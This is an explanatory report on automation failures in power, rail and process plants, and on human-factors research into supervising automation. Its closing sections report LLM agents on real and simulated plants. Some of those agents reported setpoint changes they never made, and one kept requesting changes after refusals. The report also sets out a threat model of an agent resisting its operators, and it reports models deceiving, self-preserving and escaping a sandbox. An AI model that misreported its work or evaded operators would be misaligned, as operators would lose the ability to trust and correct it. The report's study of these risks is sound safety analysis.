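At 16:52 on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line in Cambridgeshire, and power stations producing at least 2,000 MW, about twice the British grid operator's reserve, disconnected almost together. According to the Energy Emergencies Executive Committee's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), the frequency fell from 50 to 48.8 Hz, and automatic load shedding then cut off more than a million customers. All of them had power again within 45 minutes, but the committee, which brings together government and the energy industry, found that companies'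 own automatic safety systems had caused the wider disruption.

The railway was the worst affected, although it kept its electricity almost everywhere and most trains ran normally. The exceptions were two types of commuter train, Class 700 and Class 717, which Siemens built and Govia Thameslink Railway (GTR) operates. According to the Office of Rail and Road's *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020), their software disconnected the motors within a fifth of a second of the frequency falling below 49 Hz. The frequency stayed below that level for only about 33 seconds, but 29 trains stayed locked out afterwards.

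The drivers' first attempts to restart their trains failed. GTR's control centre then diagnosed the problem and radioed instructions for a "battery reset", which revived seven trains. The other 22 needed a technician to come and connect a laptop.

The difference was the software version. Siemens had realised that a driver might use the battery reset without knowing why the train had shut down. If the cause was a damaged component, restoring the power could start a fire or electrocute someone. Siemens therefore added a permanent lock-out, which only a technician could clear, for faults that a restart might make worse, and it counted low supply frequency as one of them.

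A permanent lock-out makes sense for a damaged train, but these trains were undamaged. The regulator understands that the software cuts the power at an abnormal frequency to prevent electrical interference with the signals. That danger ends when the frequency recovers, so the train could restart by itself. Siemens said the original design had the motors come back on automatically above 49.5 Hz. The company accepted that a brief drop in frequency should not have caused a permanent lock-out.

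GTR had 18 technicians to send out at first, and some trains were in places that were hard to reach. If each visit took an hour and a half, including the journey, the first 18 trains could move after an hour and a half and the last four after three hours. People also had to go to the equipment and reset it at Amazon's Tokyo data centre two weeks later, but GTR's trains were spread over a railway network. On the stranded trains, batteries ran only some essential equipment, such as emergency lighting and fans, according to RAIL's *Software prevented GTR Desiro City's from being reset*.

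The stopped trains held up others, including two trains of a different type that had nothing wrong with them but were stuck because of the lock-outs. Across the network, train companies cancelled 371 trains and partly cancelled 220, and another 873 ran late, according to The Register (2020), citing the energy regulator's report. The rail regulator says that full service resumed within 24 hours, but the government's committee says that major delays continued into 11 August, two days after the power cut.

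The number of trains that shut down is also uncertain. An interim government report, quoted by Resilience First (2019), put it at 60 and said drivers had restarted about half of them. The rail regulator later put it at 29. That figure may leave out trains that recovered quickly, but the regulator's report does not explain the difference.

### Testing more than one machine

GTR was still installing the new software when the power failed, so some trains had the old version, which drivers could reset. If GTR had finished the update, all 29 trains would probably have needed a technician. Having two versions in the fleet was accidental, but it helped, much as different settings would have made Virginia's data centres less likely to disconnect together.

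According to the regulator, nobody had foreseen the problem because most permanent lock-outs result from a fault on one train, and such faults rarely occur on many trains at once. A change in the grid's frequency, however, reaches all the trains at the same time. Siemens appears to have given no weight to the disruption this could cause when it chose the conditions for a permanent lock-out.

A test on one train would not have revealed this problem, because the train would have stopped and a technician would have reset it, as specified. To find the problem, engineers would have had to calculate how many trains a single event could stop and how long the available technicians would need to reach the last one. Waymo could have made the same calculation for dark traffic signals from its own records of how often its cars sent requests for help.

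Siemens agreed to remove low frequency from the causes of a permanent lock-out, and the regulator asked it to review the other causes. Some of those can stay, since a technician who inspects a train with damaged wiring may prevent a fire. But after a drop in the grid's frequency, a technician has nothing to inspect on the train, and the software itself can check whether the frequency has recovered.

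## Experiments on people who supervise automatic systems

More technicians would have restarted Britain's stranded trains sooner, but extra staff help less when the person who has to take over is out of practice or doesn't know what state the plant is in. Laws that require human oversight of AI assume that people can take over when they need to. Psychologists have tested this assumption for decades, mostly on student volunteers. Their experiments suggest that the more an automatic system has been doing for people, the worse they recover when it fails. The few studies of professionals give less clear results.

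### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft. She wrote that designers automate because they think operators are unreliable, but they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. Operators are left with the rest, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and automation makes both tasks harder.

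Operators who take over from an automatic system need skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setpoint smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. After years of watching a screen, the experienced operator may control the plant like a beginner again. The operator then has trouble telling whether a swinging temperature comes from the original fault or from their own corrections. Since people usually take over when something is already wrong, they need more skill than the job once required.

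Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over in an emergency does not have that long. In the heated tank, for example, the liquid passes its safe limit six to twelve minutes after the flow stops.

Experiments from the 1940s onwards have shown that even motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Automated systems therefore need alarms to detect faults, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

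Bainbridge points out that if a company installs a computer because it can weigh more factors than any operator, and do it faster, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable. The staff at Yokkaichi who phoned a colleague to ask if they could stop the learned controller were in this position.

A good controller can also hide a developing fault. Suppose scale builds up on the tank's steam coil, and the coil loses 5% of its original heating capacity each month. A controller that corrects all of the remaining error keeps the liquid at 70 °C by gradually opening the steam valve further. After nine months the valve is 91% open and the temperature is still 70 °C. After ten it is fully open, and a month later the tank has cooled to 65 °C. An operator who watched only the temperature would see normal readings for ten months and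 then a sudden drop. Bainbridge proposed that the automatic system report unusual valve movements as well as unusual temperatures.

She ran no experiments for the paper. She based her argument on other people's studies, many of them small, and on her knowledge of particular plants. At one plant, managers had to stay through the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

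### Two ways to describe how much is automated

To test ideas like these, researchers needed a way to rank systems by how automated they are. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, MIT engineers studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, proposed ten levels of automation. This is the usual later wording, slightly shortened.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
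| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them down to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person objects within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it judges that necessary |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person |

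Google's first cooling program, which only gave advice, was at level 4. A Waymo car that waits for a remote assistant at a dark traffic signal is at level 5. The operator is in the loop at level 5 and on the loop at levels 6 and 7.

The scale mainly describes decisions, so in 2000 Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens divided the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. A program that collects the tank's readings automates the first. If it also predicts that the tank will overheat in six minutes, it automates the second. If it recommends closing the steam valve, it automates the third, and if it closes the valve itself, it automates the fourth. A safety instrumented system automates all four functions for one specific danger.

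Some engineers have found scales of automation levels of little use. Jamieson and Skraaning report in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that several airlines wrote policies around fixed levels and later dropped them, because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other aids on and off in combinations that can't be ranked on a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. The same difficulty arises in process plants, where one operator may supervise hundreds of automatic loops, several sequences and an optimiser at once.

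### Recovering after a failure

People who supervise automation often respond to its failure more slowly or less accurately than people who had been doing the task by hand. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested it with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts, helped students make decisions. They compared five levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, and then made the expert system fail.

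Students whose situation awareness had been low took longer to decide after the failure. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, understanding it and being able to predict what comes next. Researchers often measure it by freezing a simulation and asking participants questions about it. Endsley and Kiris concluded that awareness fell mainly because the students were reading the expert system's answers instead of working things out themselves. The students kept more awareness with intermediate levels of automation.

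A later experiment, reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), compared levels of automation in another simulated control task and produced different results. Situation awareness tended to rise with the level of automation, as did reported workload. Recovery after a failure was almost unrelated to situation awareness.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments to look for an overall pattern. They ranked the versions of the automation in each experiment from least to most automated, ranked the results, and measured how well the two orders agreed using Kendall's tau (τ). Leaving ties aside, this is

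τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Suppose an experiment compares three versions, and people recover worse with each step up in automation. All three pairs are in the opposite order, so τ is −1. If the two most automated versions change places, two pairs are in the opposite order and one in the same order, and τ is −1/3. The averages across experiments were:

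| Measure | Experiments | Average τ with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore helped while it worked and hurt when it failed. Wickens and his colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. A designer cannot tell from the averages how large the harm would be, because Kendall's tau uses only the order of the results. A version that delayed recovery by one second would count the same as one that delayed it by a minute, if both differences were statistically significant.

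The harm seemed greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. Only two of the nine experiments on recovery tested this change, and their average for performance after a failure was −0.90. Both came from a team that included two of the meta-analysis's authors. With that limited evidence, designers could still adopt a simple rule of letting the computer interpret the readings but leaving the choice of action to a person.

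*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tested the same distinction with many more people. In the experiment, 204 students directed simulated air traffic for 90 minutes. For half of them, a program highlighted pairs of aircraft that might come too close, and the students decided whether to move one. For the other half, the program moved the aircraft itself. The program missed six of 30 conflicts in both groups. The students who had been choosing the actions themselves resolved the missed conflicts faster.

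Griffiths and colleagues also paused the simulation every three minutes to ask how the students felt. Students caught fewer of the conflicts that the automation missed when they were more tired or busier than usual. They caught more when they trusted the automation more than usual, although in the team's previous experiment a rise in trust had slowed people down. Some researchers hope to build systems that shift work between the operator and the automation according to the operator's state, but they would first need to know whether more trust improves or worsens performance.

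### Automation bias

Some people don't take over from the automatic system. They may miss a problem because the system did not point it out, which researchers call an error of omission, or follow its advice when the advice is wrong, which is an error of commission. Automation bias is the tendency to make either error. An operator who relied on an optimiser's alerts would commit an error of omission by overlooking a rising temperature that it did not flag. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical grid operator who approves an AI assistant's unsafe switching advice, which would be an error of commission.

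Onnasch and colleagues counted both such errors and wrong answers to questions about the simulation as signs of poor situation awareness. The −0.29 in the table therefore combines what people knew with what they did.

Telling operators to check everything can make their performance worse. Bainbridge mentions an experiment in which people performed worse with a computer's help than without it, because they still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer's as well. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on cars that partly drive themselves as mixed, with some studies reporting that drivers look away from the road much more and others not.

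### Students and licensed operators

Fourteen of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis used students. Of the other four, only one measured recovery after a failure. It tested air traffic controllers and found no difference in recovery between degrees of automation.

Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack effect may hold only for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020), they then tested it on licensed nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator, a complete replica of a control room connected to a model of the plant. The crews carried out procedures either without help from a computerised system or with one of three increasing degrees of help. Situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the effect predicts, and the crews handled failures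 no worse with more automation than with less.

Four researchers, three of whom had worked on the meta-analysis, objected in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues). Their main point, a strong one, is that a valve in the simulated plant failed while the system that helped the crews kept working. A working aid should help people deal with a broken valve, but the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid itself breaks or gives bad advice.

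Wickens and colleagues also doubted the measure of awareness, which tested whether crews knew which readings were important at a given moment. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in performance. The crews also reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation.

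Both sides have a stake in the answer, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real workplaces. The nuclear experiment is fairly good evidence that automation which keeps working need not make a trained crew worse at handling a fault elsewhere in the plant. But a learned controller can itself go wrong, and almost nobody has tested how a trained crew copes when that happens.

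Researchers use students largely because operators are hard to recruit. *Real-Time Fatigue Monitoring Using sEMG and HRV Sensors for Industrial Operators*, a study of fatigue in nuclear control rooms, recruited 23 male students with an average age under 20. It explains that licensed operators have little time left after their shifts and training. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, draws on evidence including experiments with licensed operators, records of their training sessions and studies of novices, and says each kind has weaknesses.

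Students probably do worse than operators in one respect, because they know little about the plant, but they have an easier time in others. The students in the air traffic experiment had practised by hand for half an hour on the same day, so their skills had no time to fade. Their automation also failed about once every 15 minutes, which gave them good reason to keep watching. At Yokkaichi, by contrast, the company reported no problem caused by the controller in more than four years. An afternoon's trial cannot reproduce such a long period without problems, so it may well underestimate how far people's attention and skill decline.

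### AI advice in a control room

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, came closer to the conditions of a chemical plant by building a simulator of one that makes formaldehyde from methanol. They divided 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, into four equal groups. The first group had all the alarms and paper procedures. The second had a reduced set of alarms. The third had the reduced alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both of these plus an AI system that gave advice.

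In the hardest of the three scenarios, the cooling in one part of the plant failed and set off a flood of alarms. The participants could not repair the cooling from the control room, so for 18 minutes they had to keep the reactor from overheating or shutting down, after which a colleague outside would fix the fault. This is a realistic test of supervision, because operators often have to keep a plant stable until somebody reaches the broken equipment.

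The groups were small for measuring the effect of the AI advice. Only a comparison of the last two groups, with 23 people in each, isolates that effect. If half of the people without AI advice kept the reactor running, nearly nine in ten of those with it would have to succeed for an experiment of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller benefit or harm would still matter to a plant, but the experiment would not reliably detect it.

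Amazu and colleagues also looked for early signs that a person was about to fail, such as slow reactions or the number of procedures and screens they opened. Some of these signs helped predict the outcome. Plants already record most of this data in their control systems, so they could warn a supervisor without making operators wear eye-trackers. A warning would be most useful during an alarm flood, when operators have the least time to say that they are falling behind.

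### Milford Haven, 24 July 1994

The best-known alarm flood happened at a Texaco refinery near Milford Haven in Wales. A thunderstorm disturbed several units on the morning of 24 July 1994, and operators spent about five hours trying to steady them. Early that afternoon, about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. The controls were conventional and did not use AI.

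A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, according to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by HSE, Britain's safety regulator. Liquid that should have left through the valve built up in the process equipment and eventually spilled into the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas. The company had modified the flare system without assessing the consequences. The flare system could not remove the liquid fast enough, and an outlet pipe broke.

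The operators could have shut the unit down, and HSE says they should have. But to see the need, they had to realise that more liquid was entering the process than leaving it, and none of their screens gave an overview from which they could work that out. They had alarms instead. In about the last eleven minutes, two operators received 275 of them:

11 × 60 ÷ 275 = 2.4 seconds per alarm

If the two operators had divided the alarms evenly, each would have had 4.8 seconds to read an alarm, understand it, choose a response and carry it out. At a more realistic 30 seconds per alarm, they could have dealt with 44 and would have had 231 left, a backlog that grows in the same way as the queue of robotaxi requests. Operators in that situation tend to silence alarms without reading them, so an important alarm gets no more attention than the rest. The two operators never regained control of the unit,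 and emergency crews had to deal with the fires.

### Rules for alarms

The accident helped persuade companies that alarms need to be designed and maintained like any other equipment. In 1999 EEMUA, a British-based association of companies that run industrial plants, published a guide on alarms that became the usual reference. An American standard, ISA-18.2, followed in 2009 and an international one, IEC 62682, in 2014.

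In alarm management, an alarm is a signal that requires a timely response from the operator, so a message that the operator can only note doesn't count. In a process called rationalisation, engineers and operators review every alarm in the plant, often thousands. For each one they record what has gone wrong, what the operator should do, how long the operator has to do it and what happens otherwise. They delete alarms that need no action and rank the rest by urgency and consequences. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, similarly concluded from Milford Haven that every alarm should have a documented response, and that there should be no more alarms than an operator can effectively monitor.

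The guides also suggest limits on the alarm rate. On a normal day, one alarm every ten minutes per operator is very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. Ten or more alarms per operator within ten minutes count as a flood. At Milford Haven, the operators received 250 alarms every ten minutes, or 125 each, which is more than twelve times the flood threshold.

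Average alarm rates can be misleading, because a plant with 144 alarms in one hour and none for the rest of the day averages one every ten minutes. Rationalisation is less effective against floods than against daily nuisance alarms, because many of the alarms in a flood are valid. If 50 heated tanks share a steam supply and it fails, all 50 will trigger low-temperature alarms. Engineers can program the system to show a single alarm for the lost steam and hide the others. But if one of those tanks is also cooling because of a leak, the program will hide the only alarm that would have revealed it.

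### What the evidence means for design

Keeping people involved in choosing actions is the design choice with the most direct experimental support, from Endsley and Kiris in 1995 to Griffiths and colleagues thirty years later. But Onnasch and colleagues found no level of automation that gave the benefits without the drawbacks, and they doubted the popular advice that a medium level is best. Involving people also gives them more work, which led Google's operators to ask for automatic control. A 90-minute experiment would be unlikely to show that burden. When events are too fast, people can't be involved in this way. Bainbridge wrote that if a process can fail within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response, and that if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

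The evidence for displays that explain what the automation is doing is limited. The 2014 meta-analysis found no sign that better displays helped people to recover, though it included few experiments on the question. Explanations also affect people differently. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, students expected AI to affect their work more than experienced controllers did, and were more willing to use it. A designer who tested a display only on students could therefore overestimate how well operators would accept it. Willingness to use a system is also a poor guide to whether people will notice when it is wrong.

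Bainbridge also worried that a display ideal for normal running could hide the start of an abnormal condition, and that one that made everything obvious might leave operators with nothing to learn. For the most important readings, she favoured directly wired instruments, which would keep working through a computer failure like the one in Tokyo. For a learned controller, the simplest useful display may be a record of its valve positions over the past months, which would have shown the scale on the tank's coil long before the temperature fell.

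The case for regular manual practice rests on strong reasoning but indirect evidence, because none of these experiments followed operators for long enough to measure the loss of skill. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift. If a controller cuts steam use by 40%, as the companies say the one at Yokkaichi does, half an hour of manual control in each eight-hour shift would still leave a saving of 37.5%. Where practising on the real plant is too dangerous, operators need a simulator. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, which presents arguments but no experiments, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) also call for heavy investment in simulator training before companies give AI more control of infrastructure. But a simulator can reproduce only faults that someone has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted operators to practise general ways of investigating a problem as well as fixed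 responses. She also pointed out that operators of the most reliable automation may need the most training, because they get the least experience.

Alarm limits are based more on surveys and engineers' experience than on controlled experiments, and the exact thresholds are debatable. But some limit is clearly needed, because no amount of training would let two people respond properly to an alarm every 2.4 seconds. AI could help by grouping alarms that have the same cause, but Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a steady stream of AI alerts and suggestions can overload operators just as alarms do. A company that adds an AI adviser to a control room should count the adviser's messages towards the alarm limit.

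## What general-purpose AI agents would add: scenarios, forecasts and tests

A general-purpose AI agent can issue commands to a plant itself, whereas an AI adviser in a control room leaves the operator to turn its advice into commands. The agent consists of a large language model connected to tools, such as programs for reading the plant's instruments and changing its setpoints. The model reads the latest information, picks a tool, receives the result and repeats these steps until the task seems finished.

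The learned controller at Yokkaichi uses a fixed set of readings to adjust two valves. An agent can also read alarms, manuals and incident reports, and try to handle faults it was not trained for. Plant owners may well want that flexibility, but it means engineers cannot list in advance everything an agent might do.

Some researchers argue that general-purpose AI agents will make people more likely to lose control of physical systems, or make control harder to regain. This could happen if an agent makes a mistake or has the wrong settings, if many agents interact badly, or if an agent works against its operators. Researchers have tested agents for mistakes on simulated industrial plants and on a real one. There is much less evidence about interacting agents, and the evidence that an agent might resist its operators comes from computer systems, not industrial plants.

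### When an agent makes a mistake

Several things have to go wrong before an agent's mistake makes operators lose control of a plant. The agent must misread the situation or choose a harmful action. The control system must accept the command, which it normally will if the value is within the permitted range. The process must then approach a limit faster than an operator can notice and correct the mistake. The separate protection must also fail to cover that danger, or cause trouble elsewhere by shutting the plant down.

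*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested the early steps on a simulated plant that makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. The plant has eight control loops, 22 alarms and 11 separate safety functions. The agent could change setpoints, cut production or start a spare pump, but had no control over the safety functions. The 20 scenarios involved pump failures, tank leaks, wrong sensor readings or loss of cooling. When nobody intervened, the plant shut down in 18 of them. In most versions of the test, it shut down in only five to eight with agents built on three small language models.

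Much of that gain came from starting a spare pump when the main one failed, which many plants already do automatically. The researchers also compared the agents with an unattended plant, not with human operators, so the results do not show that an agent would do better than the people it might replace.

Some of the agents' actions made things worse. In one scenario, the drum that collects liquid from the top of the column began to leak. A level controller normally draws less liquid from the drum when the level falls below a setpoint. The agent lowered the setpoint, so the controller kept drawing liquid from the leaking drum, and the plant shut down 13 minutes after the leak began instead of 36. In another scenario, an agent kept the plant running while a hydrogen vent was partly blocked. But its repeated changes to production and pressure upset the column, and the plant shut down about 50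 minutes after the fault ended.

Vyas and Mercangöz also compared ways of checking a command before it takes effect. The table gives the number of shutdowns in 20 scenarios for two of the models. GPT-5 nano could make a new decision every five minutes, while Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, made one only when something new happened.

| Check on each command | GPT-5 nano | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
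| None, beyond whether the plant can carry it out | 9 | 13 |
| Second opinion from the same model | 11 | 15 |
| Simulation of the next 30 minutes | 5 | 12 |
| Fixed rules about evidence, authority and procedure | 5 | 7 |
| Fixed rules and simulation | 6 | 9 |

The second opinion did not help in either case, perhaps because a model that proposes a bad action is also likely to approve it. The two emergency cooling modes in Tokyo had a similar weakness, since both depended on the same controllers. Small differences in the table mean little because the researchers ran each combination only once. When GPT-5 nano also made decisions only after new events, the plant shut down five to seven times regardless of the check.

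The simulation also gave the agents extra time, because its clock stopped while they worked. The average decision took between 8 seconds and almost 7 minutes, depending on the model and the check. When the pump that returns liquid to the column fails, the plant shuts down in just under 7 minutes, and the monitoring program needs about two minutes of that time to confirm the fault. The slowest agents would therefore have responded too late in a real plant.

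These models are far weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, which might avoid some of the errors. But in a small additional test, neither a somewhat larger model nor more information about the plant reliably helped. Both models sometimes proposed pumping more liquid out of a drum that was already running dry.

### An agent on a real plant

Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, let agents change setpoints on a working plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. The plant dries and cools air for a test chamber. In each run, the agent had to raise either the air's humidity or its temperature slightly, into a target band. It succeeded in 12 of 14 runs.

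A fixed program checked every command to see whether the agent was allowed to change that setpoint, and by how much. It refused 25 of the 61 commands. Some refusals were bound to happen, because the researchers had deliberately not told the agents which setpoint they could use. But one agent kept asking for changes after it had used up its allowance, until the test ended after five refusals in a row.

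The agents' reports were less reliable than their actions. In at least four runs, they described setpoint changes they had never made. One agent issued no commands for more than three hours, but its messages listed five changes, four of them with values it claimed to have read back from the plant. It noticed twice that the setpoint had not moved, and blamed the plant both times. An operator who believed those messages might have looked for a fault in the equipment, as an operator might with the two coupled tanks.

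Most runs used GLM-5.2, a large model that companies can run on their own computers. In each of its runs, between 24% and 68% of its factual claims had no support in the information it had just received. For gpt-5.6-sol, which checked the plant before every reply, the range was 4% to 19%. Better models may make fewer unsupported claims, but an operator would still be safer relying on the checking program's record of commands than on the agent's account.

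Joo and Kim also tested whether agents learn from a plant's past by giving four models old incidents to diagnose and a tool for searching the operating journal. The agents used the tool in only 4 of 80 trials. When the researchers put the relevant lesson into the agent's instructions, the diagnoses improved. A company that installs an agent therefore can't assume it will look up what happened the last time an alarm sounded.

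### Agents and power grids

In tests on simulated grids, agents have mostly done the work of analysts, not dispatchers. In *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026), agents looked for pairs of line failures that would overload the rest of a small grid. The grid's 46 lines form 1,035 pairs, and an agent could check only 80. The best language model tested, GPT-5.5, found 30% of the 20 worst pairs on average. A simple rule, checking the most heavily loaded lines first, found 52%. The agents also had a tool for adjusting generation to reduce the danger, but none of the language models used it.

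A dispatcher who relied on GPT-5.5's list would have missed 14 of the 20 worst pairs on average, and a well-written list would not show that they were missing. *AI Agents Executing an RMS and EMT Ride-Through Workflow* (2026) describes two agents that studied whether equipment on an artificial grid modelled on Texas would stay connected through a disturbance. The agents' own checks caught two errors, and the researchers caught six more. Planners need such studies to prevent losses like those in Virginia, so an uncaught error could leave a grid vulnerable long before any disturbance.

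Running a power grid is also difficult for older machine-learning methods. *RL2Grid* (2025) tested popular reinforcement-learning methods on keeping a simulated grid running for a month. On a small grid, only one method learned to do this well without hand-written rules.

Language models are also unlikely to replace field controllers. *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (2025) compared how well several controllers followed a changing temperature target. A conventional controller that predicts the process with a mathematical model had the smallest error, while the language models' results varied widely. An agent is more likely to change the existing controllers' setpoints or switch them between modes. According to the survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), researchers have hardly analysed whether a plant stays stable when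 a language model does this. This matters because a pair of controllers can be stable in one mode and run away in another, as in the example of the two tanks.

### Misconfiguration and Gartner's forecast

An agent can also do harm because people set it up badly. Its behaviour depends on its instructions, its permissions, the documents it reads and its model version. Thapa and colleagues point out that an attacker could alter a manual or a software supplier's notice that a grid assistant relies on. An out-of-date document could have the same effect. Other tools may then reuse the assistant's wrong answer, which makes the error harder to trace. Staff may also use a public chatbot for troubleshooting without telling anyone, in which case the company has set no limits on it.

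The consulting firm Gartner predicts that misconfigured AI will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028 (reported in ICTbusiness' *AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country*). Gartner analyst Wam Voster says that the next great failure may come from "a well-intentioned engineer, a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal". He also argues that complex models are so opaque that even their developers cannot always predict the effect of a small change.

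These are reasons to think such an accident is possible, but they do not explain the date. Gartner gives no data, method or probability with the forecast, and does not say how large a shutdown has to be to count or whether "AI" includes a narrow controller like the one at Yokkaichi. Gartner sells advice on managing such risks, so it has an interest in drawing attention to them.

The forecast is less bold than it sounds, because an accident in any G20 country would fulfil it. Nineteen countries belong to the group, along with the European Union and the African Union. If the deadline is the end of 2028, two years remain, or 38 country-years. With a yearly chance p in each country, the chance of at least one such accident is

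1 − (1 − p)³⁸

This reaches one half when p is about 1.8%, or one accident per country every 55 years. Nobody has good enough data to tell whether the true figure is higher or lower. Mistakes in settings can stop infrastructure, as they did in the lock-outs on Britain's trains, but those involved conventional software. A similar accident would meet Gartner's wording only if AI were responsible.

### When many agents interact

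Agents that work well alone could still cause trouble together. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, describes how this might happen on a future power grid. In its scenario, some agents run household batteries and appliances, others pool thousands of homes and trade their electricity, and others help run the national grid and its links to other countries.

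One danger is herding. A favourable weather forecast leads some trading agents to buy electricity, which raises the price slightly. Other agents buy because the price is rising, and the trade press reports the trend, which attracts more buyers. Prices stop reflecting the actual supply, then crash when a power station fails or traders take their profits.

A second danger is that the agents could learn to coordinate through their own signals, which people cannot read. Operators would then be unable to tell normal messages from faulty ones. An unusual event could break the coordination because the agents learned the signals under different conditions, and so could an attacker who had worked out the code. Pieces of equipment that had worked together would then work against each other, and the disturbance could spread through the grid.

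The researchers cite other studies to support individual steps, including work on herding in energy markets during oil-price crises, but they did not simulate the whole sequence. The weakest step is the one from the market to the physical grid, because a price crash does not by itself cut off anyone's electricity.

Suppose 400,000 homes each have a 5-kilowatt battery run by an AI agent, and all the agents use the same model. When the price jumps, every battery switches from charging to discharging. Within seconds, the grid loses 2,000 MW of demand and gains 2,000 MW of supply, a change of 4,000 MW. That is slightly more than the load that left Virginia's grid in July 2026. If the agents instead spread the switch over 15 minutes, the change would be about 270 MW a minute, which is much easier for operators to manage.

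Even without general-purpose agents, a timer or a simple price rule could cause this common-mode response by switching every battery at once. Agents might make the response harder to foresee, because a model, like any learned policy, is harder to interpret than a timer's setting. Thapa and colleagues add that a shared model can link companies that have no physical connection, so engineers would not find the link on a map of pipes and power lines.

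The same model may soon be able to run very different plants. In *A multi-domain physical AI agent for operating energy systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to operate a simulated nuclear reactor, a simulated steam turbine cycle and a real hydraulic generator. It controlled the generator for 53.6 minutes, issuing a command about every seven seconds. The average error was 0.41 milliwatts, which suggests the generator was very small. If companies used copies of one model at many plants, a flaw in it could affect all of them.

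The best experimental evidence so far suggests that one AI agent's error does not always lead to an unsafe action by another. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) simulated a rural electricity network run by a chain of three AI agents. The first predicted supply and demand, the second estimated voltages, and the third controlled the batteries and limited renewable output. The researchers inserted errors into the work of the first two agents 257 times. The errors often reached the third agent's messages, but only three, or about 1%, led to an unsafe action.

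The last agent's own errors caused most of the unsafe actions. In the worst case, it got a unit or scale wrong and pushed the voltage to 6.7% above normal, past the 5% limit, although every instrument was working correctly. The rate for the other two may be low because the network usually ran well within its limits. The same errors might do more harm on a grid as close to its limits as Spain's was in April 2025.

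None of the experiments described here linked one plant or grid to another, and no published test appears to have put a different general-purpose agent in charge of each of several connected plants. Fadhili has several learned agents, but they are narrow and share a single gas-treatment unit. Researchers could start with two simulated plants that exchange steam or electricity, give each its own agent, and compare the results with tests of each agent alone. Until someone runs such a test, arguments about interacting agents must rely on scenarios and on accidents with simpler controllers.

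### When an agent works against its operators

To take control of a plant from its operators, an agent would first need a reason to resist them, such as avoiding a shutdown that would stop it from completing its task. It would have to work out which of its actions people would notice. It would also need access beyond its normal tools, perhaps through a stolen password, and a way to use that access to reach the plant's control system. It would then have to keep the operators from seeing or undoing its actions, and get past protective devices and people who can close a valve by hand.

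*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes warning signs of the early steps towards loss of control. Researchers have seen advanced models deceive people, act to preserve themselves and show some ability to copy themselves. In July 2026, according to the evaluation group METR, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped an environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into another company's systems. That incident is evidence about digital systems, not industrial plants.

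None of the plant tests gives a clear example of resistance. No agent bypassed the checking program to change a setpoint. Joo and Kim's agent reported changes it had not made, which could look like deception, but it also told the researchers when it saw that the setpoint had not moved, so confusion is more likely.

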